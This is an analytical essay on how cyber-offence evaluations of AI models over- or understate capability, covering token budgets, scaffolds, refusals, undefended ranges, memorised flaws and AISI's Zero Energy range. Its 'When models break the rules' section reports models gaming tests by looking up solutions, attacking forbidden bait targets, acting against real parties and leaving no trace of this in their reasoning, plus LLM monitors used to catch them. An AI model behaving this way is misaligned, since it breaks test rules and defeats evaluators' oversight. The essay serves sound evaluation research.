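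Budgets may also matter less for defence than for attack. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench and on BOTS v1, a public exercise in which an investigator searches a fictional company's security logs to answer questions about two attacks. On Cybench, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4% when the spending limit per attempt rose from $0.80 to $2.10. On BOTS, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

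These two comparisons cover different levels of spending, so they don't prove that extra money affects attack and defence differently. But the strongest models came close to their best BOTS results within about 20 tool calls, which suggests that a modest budget is enough for this kind of investigation. Some models could also answer many of the questions without searching the logs, presumably because the exercise has been public since 2017, and a bigger budget doesn't help them on those questions.

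### Tools and scaffolds

In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic set six models to attack ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. No model completed an attack on any network unaided, and only one stole even a single file. The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit they had built for this kind of attack. Anthropic reported that models using it fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others.

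Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, extended the work to MHBench, where the Incalmo scaffold raised the number of successes from 3 to 37. They found that the toolkit mattered more than model size. Even the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most of the networks with it. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

The higher score, achieved with the toolkit, may overstate how well the model would do on other networks. Anthropic cautions that the researchers built some of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind, and that it would need new tools to threaten real networks. Singer and colleagues argue, however, that it can handle unfamiliar network layouts if the flaws in them are publicly known. The score without the toolkit is a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do with the same model.

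By early 2026 a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, could do some of this without the Incalmo toolkit. In Anthropic's tests, it used ordinary open-source tools and succeeded on the Equifax simulation in 2 of 5 trials. Without Incalmo, it still made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 ranges. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

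Without the toolkit, the older Sonnet 3.5 gave up on the Equifax simulation before it found its targets, but with the toolkit it completed the attack. Anthropic thinks this suggests that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. If so, the test without the toolkit correctly measured what Sonnet 3.5 could do alone but missed its ability to plan. A test with better tools can then give early warning of what later models will do unaided. The warning here is narrow, though, because the attack relied on a famous flaw from 2017, which Sonnet 4.5 recognised at once. A network with obscure flaws would be a harder test.

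RAND's retest shows an even larger change, but more than the tools changed. In the original experiment, people had eight hours and the help of chatbots running the best models of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues report that the chatbots made no statistically significant difference and that almost nobody, even among participants with some security background, solved the harder challenges. In the retest, which cost under $20, Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved them all, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

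Within a year, the first experiment's result was badly wrong as a measure of what AI could add to an attack. But the retest can't separate the effect of using newer models in 2026 from the effect of letting them act on the target directly instead of advising a novice who typed the commands. At least one attempt was also easier than it should have been, because an agent used progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about attacks, since it suggests that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

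Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American defence contractor, claims in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk", because the risk comes from the whole system of model, scaffold, tools and autonomy. The Incalmo results support this. "In isolation" here means without a good scaffold and tools, not in a small environment.

Booz Allen's own tests give less support to the idea that small environments understate what AI can do. The firm had 18 models attack a realistic company network and scored them from the network's logs. In the first round, 17 got in but only one could carry out the whole attack. That looks more like the gap between doing single tasks and completing an attack, which would make small environments overstate ability. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the claim that they understate it. In its report, the firm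 promotes its own benchmark, the Cyber Weapon Index, and urges the United States to speed up its work on AI attack and defence, which is the kind of work Booz Allen sells.

### Refusals that look like inability

A model's safety training can lower its score more than any budget limit does. In the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, scored 65.8%, and 39 of its 40 failures were refusals. From these scores alone, Sol would seem much less capable than Terra.

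Leaving out the refused attempts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may refuse some kinds of task more often than others, and the remaining tasks may be easier. Kassianik and colleagues also identified refusals partly by searching for typical phrases, which is an imperfect method. Still, a refusal rate of 91% or 100% makes the score useless as a measure of what the model could do with its safeguards off.

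### Tests that are too easy

Cybench is the clearest case of saturation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model was tested on 35 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, ten times each, and succeeded every time. Anthropic judged Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models, and said Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's CTF-style tests.

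Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 has reached this point. In the runs by Kassianik and colleagues, it succeeded in every Cybench attempt except the seven it refused, even with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Anthropic also found that some earlier scores were too low because its grading software had marked correct answers as wrong.

AISI's narrow suite is partly saturated. It can no longer measure how long a task the best models can handle, but it can still rank models, since even GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of their attempts on the expert tier. The token cap helps keep the suite useful by making the tasks artificially harder, but the cap, like saturation, leads the suite to understate what models can do.

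Evaluators can also make differences between models visible again by using harder tasks of the same size. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym's single-program tasks. It also built a new test from 50 groups of Firefox crashes, run in one container that held the browser's JavaScript engine without several of the browser's usual protections. Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

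A model's score on a small test can partly reflect which bugs it chooses to work on. When Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs from the Firefox test, the score of the weaker Sonnet 4.6 went up. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had been spending its effort on those two bugs, which it could not exploit, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly.

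### Bigger networks need bigger budgets

Making the environment larger doesn't remove these limits. The networks in the Incalmo study had dozens of machines, and models achieved almost nothing on them until the researchers improved the tools. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the 2.5-million-token cap.

A fixed budget in fact becomes more restrictive as the environment grows. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The relationship was roughly

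T ∝ h^α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0

where T is the number of tokens and h the human time. If a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. There is a lot of variation around this trend, and newer models may need fewer tokens. But an evaluator who replaced one-hour puzzles with a 20-hour range would need about 8 to 20 times the budget just to give the model the same chance to finish. With the old budget, the larger environment would understate the model more than the puzzles did.

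Premise (2) therefore gives good support to (3) when someone treats a score from a capped test with basic tools as the limit of what a model can do. It gives much less support to (4). Larger ranges help with saturation because a long attack leaves more room for models to differ, but harder small tasks can also help, and the best models now complete some of the ranges. AISI has responded to its July findings mainly by testing frontier models at several budgets, without changing the environments. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget rises.

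## How test environments make attacks easier

Extra tokens and better tools correct errors that make a model's score too low. Other features of test environments make the score too high, which is the main objection to premise (3), that small environments understate what AI can do. Most test networks have no defenders, and evaluators often switch off protections that real software has. Models may also already know the answers, or break the rules to get them.

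### Ranges without defenders

AISI has continued to warn about the limits of its ranges as models' scores on them have risen. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026, after the newer Mythos checkpoint had completed both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI still said its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems. In July, AISI repeated that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Its newest range, Zero Energy, does have automated controls.

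If a test doesn't penalise a model for triggering alerts, the model can scan every machine and guess passwords thousands of times without lowering its score, so a high score doesn't show that it could have succeeded undetected. In April, AISI wrote that environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models or reveal trends, and that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. RAND's researchers want active defenders in test environments for similar reasons.

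Many companies also run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors each machine for signs of an attack and can respond automatically. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested an automated attacker called NodeZero against Microsoft's product in a lab of eight machines. In early trials the product locked accounts, isolated machines and cut off the attacker's actions, and several runs in a row produced almost no results. The open-source security tools that other studies use lack this kind of automatic response.

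Those early trials probably make the software look better than it is. Alerts left over from earlier runs had raised the machines' risk ratings, which prompted the software to step in. The researchers then began clearing the alerts between runs so that the attacks could proceed. Prinos and Brush also cite an earlier test of eleven commercial products, most of which neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks. In another study they cite, security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% concerned real attacks. Prinos and Brush both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero.

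An undefended range is a poor substitute for a well-run bank, but it may be a reasonable one for a company whose staff would miss an alert. Defences also don't always stop the strongest models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the network in Booz Allen's test as defended, and Claude Mythos reached the end of it.

### What happened when AI defended the network

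In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacking agent with and without defenders. They began with three tiers of undefended environments. In Hack The Box's commercial training labs, the agent captured all 5 flags in a lab of two machines and 14 of 27 in a lab of fifteen. On eight MHBench networks, with an hour for each, it captured 67 of 164. In the top tier, two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military and government teams, it took over nearly every machine it found. The paper reports success rates of 41% to 100% without defenders.

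The researchers then added defending agents to two of the MHBench networks and to both professional exercises. A defender could tighten a machine's settings, read its logs, block addresses and change passwords. The defenders were Claude Opus 4.6, which also ran the attacks, and alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a customer's own hardware. According to the paper's summary, the attacker's success rate fell to between 0% and 55%.

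| Environment | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines, one guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| MHBench, 6 machines, all guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 machines, one guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| MHBench, 30 machines, all guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Enterprise exercise | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
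| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

The summary leaves out the weaker defences. Its upper figure of 55% comes from the enterprise exercise, where the attacker took six machines instead of eleven when Opus 4.6 defended. When alias2-mini defended the same exercise, the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender. When only one MHBench machine had a defender, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags.

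The zeros on MHBench are also less impressive than they look. The defenders set the machines to refuse incoming connections by default, which made every server unreachable. A company that did this would lock out its customers along with the intruder, but the experiment scored defenders only on the flags they protected, not on keeping services running. The defenders finished within 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the undefended networks. These runs show that the attacker couldn't break into a closed network, but they provide little evidence about whether it could evade a defender who has to keep services running.

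In the military intelligence exercise, the defended and undefended runs differed in length. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything, and it took only 3 of 15 machines in its first session, which lasted a little over four hours. The researchers ended the defended runs, one after less than seven hours and the other after less than five, because the attacker had stopped making progress. Over similar lengths of time, then, the drop in machines taken is closer to 3 than to 16. In the alias2-mini run, the defender put its blocking rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the result of that run mainly to the strong passwords and login limits that the exercise already had.

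The enterprise exercise is a better test of a working defender. The defence slowed the attack but did not stop it. The whole attack took about 12 hours instead of 4, although the attacker took over the company's central accounts system after about 4.5 hours. The attacker got through because the defender changed the staff passwords but overlooked those on its own monitoring system. The attacker took 6 machines against the defender, compared with 11 in its better result from two undefended sessions. Even that reduction is uncertain, because the attacker also took 6 in the other undefended session, although crashing workstations held it back there.

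Each defended setup ran only once, so most of the individual results are weak evidence. The fully guarded MHBench networks are an exception, because the attacker captured no flags in any of eight runs. If it had a 30% chance of capturing at least one flag in each run, all eight runs would end without a flag only about 6% of the time.

Several features of the experiment favoured the defenders. They knew the network's layout and held the administrators' passwords, as real defenders would, but in the professional exercises they also got a 30-minute head start. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and on the intelligence exercise it set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates how well the defenders would detect a real intruder. But it also shows how an undefended range makes attacks easier, since the same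 noise would not have hindered the attacker there.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Several work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the exercises. The paper's abstract reports that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 on the enterprise exercise, but omits that alias2-mini later locked itself out of its own machine and left the company as badly compromised as if nobody had defended it. The experiment is good evidence that defenders can lower an attacker's score, but a poor guide to how much they would lower it in a real company.

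### The Firefox test

Evaluators can also make an attack easier by removing protections from the software itself. Anthropic did this in its Firefox test, which grew out of earlier work with Mozilla, the browser's maker. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147 but had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version, Anthropic used them to build the test.

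Each model made 250 attempts, five from each of the 50 groups of crashes it was given. It had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere, which ordinary web code can't do. It earned half a point for a controlled crash and a full point for running its own code. The test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without protections such as the process sandbox, which keeps an attacker who has taken over a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview ran its own code in 72.4% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%.

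The 72.4% mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview can recognise and exploit two particular bugs, not the share of Firefox flaws it could exploit. Anthropic found that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes it started from, so the result is narrower than the number of attempts makes it look. The figure would also greatly overstate the model's chance of breaking into a Firefox user's computer, because a real attacker would have to find a flaw first and, after taking over the engine, would still have to get through the process sandbox.

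The comparison between models is much more reliable, because both received the same crashes and faced the same weakened engine, and Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Anthropic removed the two favourite bugs. The test supports the conclusion that Mythos Preview is far better than Opus 4.6 at turning a known crash into control of a JavaScript engine.

### How much does a missing protection matter?

Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that switching off a protection changes which ability a test measures. They left on the usual protections of Chrome's JavaScript engine, including a memory cage, which confines the damage from a bug to one region of memory. For each of the 41 flaws, they recorded how far each model got in the best of three attempts.

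| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the cage | Got outside the cage | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

These figures give a rough idea of what a test without the cage would have found. If control inside the cage had been enough to succeed, Mythos Preview would have scored 35 instead of 18, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 16 instead of 0. Leaving out the cage would have roughly doubled the strongest model's score, made three models look capable of an attack they couldn't complete, and hidden much of the difference between those three and Mythos Preview. The estimate is rough because an attacker would still have some work to do after gaining that control.

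ExploitBench also makes attacks easier by supplying a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It runs the engine in a test program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that this setup keeps the usual hardening where the engine version supports it, but is not a full deployment of the browser.

For the strongest models, a missing protection sometimes makes little difference. OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and exploit them without help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. This first result overstated what Astra had shown it could do, but when the experts asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, it succeeded after another 12 hours.

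Other targets resisted attack. OpenAI reports that Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Anthropic reports that, in outside testing, Mythos Preview could get out of a sandbox by exploiting known flaws and configuration mistakes, but found no new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date one. On ExploitGym, Mythos solved 45 tasks with the standard protections switched on, less than a third of the number it solved without them. How far an easier test environment overstates a model's ability therefore depends on both the model and the target, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

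### A perfect score on old flaws

Memory appears to have greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original 41 flaws and 39.0% on the 20 newer ones, which became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The gap could mean that memory accounts for 61 points of Astra's score.

But the two percentages measure different things. On the original set, OpenAI combined the best results of five attempts at each flaw and gave partial credit for intermediate steps. On the newer set, it reported how often the model ran its own code. The 39.0% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number.

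Combining five attempts can raise a score a great deal. If Astra had the same 39% chance of success on each of the newer flaws, at least one attempt in five would succeed on about 92% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 0.92

If Astra instead succeeded every time on some flaws and never on the others, five attempts would give the same 39% score as one. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, so differences in scoring could explain anywhere from none to most of the gap. Partial credit matters little for Astra, which earned full marks on every old flaw, but it probably accounts for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%.

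The newer set may also be harder, since it includes attacks on official Chrome releases. OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, so even a perfect model might score below 100%. The limit of 300 turns per attempt also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when the model hit fewer limits.

Memory played some part. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw, used it to run its own code, and received full credit. An old version of a program usually contains several flaws that have since become public, so a model that remembers them has more than one way to pass. Astra also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, which is consistent with either recalling answers or finding the tasks easy.

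Astra's results on private material show that memory can't explain most of its ability. It solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, which uses privately written programs, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 22 challenges in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. Astra also found two unknown flaws while working on the newer ExploitBench set and used them in its attacks. OpenAI's figures still don't show how much of the gap in scores between the old and new sets comes from memory and how much from difficulty, because the sets differ in age, scoring and target.

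A model with internet access can look up answers it doesn't remember. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on the Hack The Box lab of fifteen machines, the agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags. When the researchers checked the record, they found that the agent had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14 of the flags.

### When models break the rules

Looking up solutions is one example of a wider problem. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined had sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task, or if the rules forbid it, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task wasn't meant to allow. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's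 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

To find these cases, AISI had another language model read the full record of each run, including reasoning and actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, while the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not.

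AISI found no clear trend for stronger models to cheat more or less often, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters more. Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't always reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for it in 87% of cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40%.

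These figures count attempts, so they don't mean that up to 14% of AISI's recorded successes are false. People review the transcripts behind AISI's published results, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in those results. The risk is greater for evaluators who don't check. AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. AISI has also found agents acting against real people and organisations during a test, which is a safety problem even if it doesn't affect the score.

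Cheating may distort results most on difficult tasks. A few false successes hardly change the score of a model that solves a task 80% of the time without cheating, but they could make up most of the score if it does so only 2% of the time. Models may also be more likely to cheat when they're stuck. AISI's most striking case occurred on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added forbidden targets as bait. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 48% of cases, while Astra never did.

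Evaluators can block many shortcuts by restricting the environment, but this may also lower the scores models earn without shortcuts. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra is offline and doesn't let the model install software during a run, whereas real attackers can use the internet and install any software they want.

### Errors that need not cancel

Tight budgets lower a score and missing defenders raise it, but the two errors need not be the same size. Suppose a model completes a 32-step undefended range 60% of the time, and would complete it 80% of the time with a bigger token budget. Now suppose a real network has the same weaknesses, but its defenders have a chance q of noticing and expelling the intruder at each step. If detection is independent of the model's other difficulties, the model's chance of success there with the bigger budget is

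P = 0.80 × (1 − q)³²

If nobody is watching, q is zero and P is 80%, so the test result was 20 points too low. If q is 1%, P is about 58%, and the two errors almost cancel. If q is 5%, P falls to about 15%, and the test result was 45 points too high. Retrying a failed step doesn't help as it does with ordinary mistakes, because each try gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

The test result is 60% in all three cases, and only the target has changed. Whether premise (3) is true therefore depends on the target. An undefended range with a tight budget probably understates the danger to a neglected network facing an attacker with plenty of money, but it probably overstates the danger to a company with good monitoring and staff who respond to it.

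The importance of memory also depends on the target. A model that recalls how to exploit a flaw from 2024 is a threat to a firm that hasn't updated its software since then, so Astra's perfect score on old flaws may be close to the relevant figure for that firm. Astra's 39% on newer flaws is a better guide for a firm that installs updates promptly, though even that may be too high because OpenAI told the model which flaws to exploit.

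## What larger and harder environments have shown

According to premise (4), larger and more realistic ranges correct the errors of small tests. If so, they should change what evaluators conclude about particular models. Results from late 2026 make it possible to check this. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, and it has published the results alongside those of two older OpenAI models. Irregular has tested both older models on real software and devices. An earlier experiment compared AI agents with professional testers on a university's live network.

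### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security architecture. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software.

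Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in having no planted attack path. AISI's designers tried to leave no way in, so a model could succeed only by finding something they had missed. Each model started on an attacker's machine connected to the network, with no password for the company's systems. AISI told it only that its goal was to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI also switched off internet access and disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

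AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none | none |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. The medians are a better guide to what an attempt normally takes than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which led much of the press coverage and took 5 hours 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also corrects a popular comparison between those five hours and AISI's five months. AISI spent the five months building the range, so the comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

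Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹². This chance drops to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval, when p is about 74%:

p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.74

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 74% to 100%. An attacker with a 74% chance of success who can try twice will succeed at least once about 93% of the time, so this uncertainty hardly matters to them. It matters more to an evaluator, who couldn't tell from twelve runs of each model whether a later model was more reliable than this one. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be due to chance. If Sol also had twelve runs, its true success rate is unlikely to be above 26%.

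According to AISI, both Astra models did original security research during the test. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, but those ranges gave models less reason to do it because each contained a route they could follow using known techniques. The new behaviour could therefore be due to the new range as well as the new models.

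Zero Energy requires models to find a target, which may be the most important thing missing from small tests. The models received about as little guidance as the RangeBench agents that had only an entry address and a goal. Although the network's designers had tried to remove its flaws, two of the models succeeded every time.

### Flaws in the range

The most serious flaw was that AISI misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began from an assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold inside the network. The results therefore show that the Astra models can take over a carefully secured network from such a foothold, but not whether they could have gained it. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately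 in the next version, starting some runs outside the network and others inside.

The mistake also weakens the claim that the range had no easy way in. Nobody planted the opening, and AISI would have closed it if anyone had noticed. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, and this one went unnoticed during a five-month build that involved a specialist firm and the NCSC. A range whose only weaknesses are its designers' errors may imitate a careful company fairly well.

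The network's security software could act automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts or tried to expel the intruder. AISI says the results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

Two technical shortcuts may also have made the attack easier. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates stored credentials from an intruder, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates the GPT-6.2 Astra runs to 10–13 November, so the network was at least two months behind on updates. Many real companies are further behind, though a well-run one would not be.

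Other simplifications could have biased the result in either direction, as they can in a CTF, even though Zero Energy is the most realistic range AISI has reported on. It is smaller than most company networks, so an attacker has less to search. But it also offers fewer ways in, because it has no staff to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in a real firm. It has no cloud systems either, although AISI notes that most organisations now rely on them.

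### What the floor supports

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve performance. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Astra models have little room to improve their success rate on Zero Energy, so any further ability would show up only as faster or cheaper solves, or as successes on harder targets.

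A success shows a model's minimum capability only under the conditions of the test, which here are safeguards off and a start inside an unmonitored network about as well secured as the one tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't show the limit of what that model can do, since AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning against treating the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC also called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's security standards. It added that the attacks would probably be detectable.

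The evidence supports both conclusions. The first follows from the lack of defenders. The second assumes only that a poorly secured network is no harder to take over than Zero Energy, which seems likely for many firms. That assumption could fail for very large networks, where finding a route through them takes longer, although enlarging the networks on RangeBench reduced success only modestly.

AISI could also say that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in the framework OpenAI uses to decide how dangerous a model is. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack, from start to finish, on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A smaller test could not support the same conclusion, because a CTF usually points to the vulnerable program and a range with a planted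 path contains an attack that somebody has already devised. Zero Energy did not point to a vulnerable program and had no planted path.

How strongly these results support the claim depends on what "hardened" means. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra included no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI had to leave some protections off and nobody was defending the network. "Hardened" can describe a network that follows good practice or a device with every protection running, and a model that can defeat such a network may not be able to defeat such a device.

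### No lasting headroom

AISI meant Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Success rates on Zero Energy jumped from zero to 100% between one model and the next. The Last Ones stayed informative for longer because AISI could compare models by how many of its 32 steps they completed, long before any of them finished. A range without a planted path has no ready-made list of steps to count. Its success rates can show that GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not which Astra model is better.

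Those two still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 40% as much. Both measures help in judging what an attacker could afford, but they reflect skill less directly than success rates do, because they partly depend on how fast OpenAI's servers produce text and what OpenAI charges for it.

The results also don't show which feature made Zero Energy difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI removed the planted path that The Last Ones had, strengthened the security controls and added automatic defences, all at once. AISI says the new range is significantly harder but can't quantify the difference. To learn how much each feature adds to the difficulty, AISI would have to change one at a time, as Jiang and colleagues did when they withheld hints on RangeBench.

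The range is still useful for testing models below the frontier. In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Zero Energy could show when an open-weight model reaches the level of GPT-6 Astra, after which anyone could run a model that capable without safeguards. AISI also intends to test other companies' models on the range.

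### One model on three kinds of test

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on single tasks, simulated campaigns and real systems, so readers can see how the assessment of one model changes with the environment. Irregular had already used the single tasks, which it calls atomic challenges, and the simulated campaigns, which make up CyScenarioBench, to test earlier models. The suite of real systems, FrontierCyber, is new.

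Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges built from real phones, routers and software such as databases. Each has a fixed starting position and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, and the system reveals a hidden flag only if the model reaches that goal. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. It keeps racks of physical devices that it can reset between runs, so every model starts from the same conditions.

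This method is meant to combine the strengths of two older ones. Benchmarks built on known flaws are easy to repeat, but a model may have memorized the answers. Searching live software for unknown flaws avoids that problem, but the outcome depends on which program the researcher picks, how long the search runs, and luck. Once someone publishes a flaw, researchers can't reuse it as a test of discovery.

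Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates and, for FrontierCyber, the shares of challenges solved:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
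| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Sol scored 4 and 6 points lower on the two kinds of atomic attack task than in Irregular's earlier report, perhaps by chance or because the tasks changed. Since a single model's scores can shift that much, Astra's 6-point lead on simulated network attacks seems unimpressive. Astra's leads on the two harder suites are far larger than these shifts.

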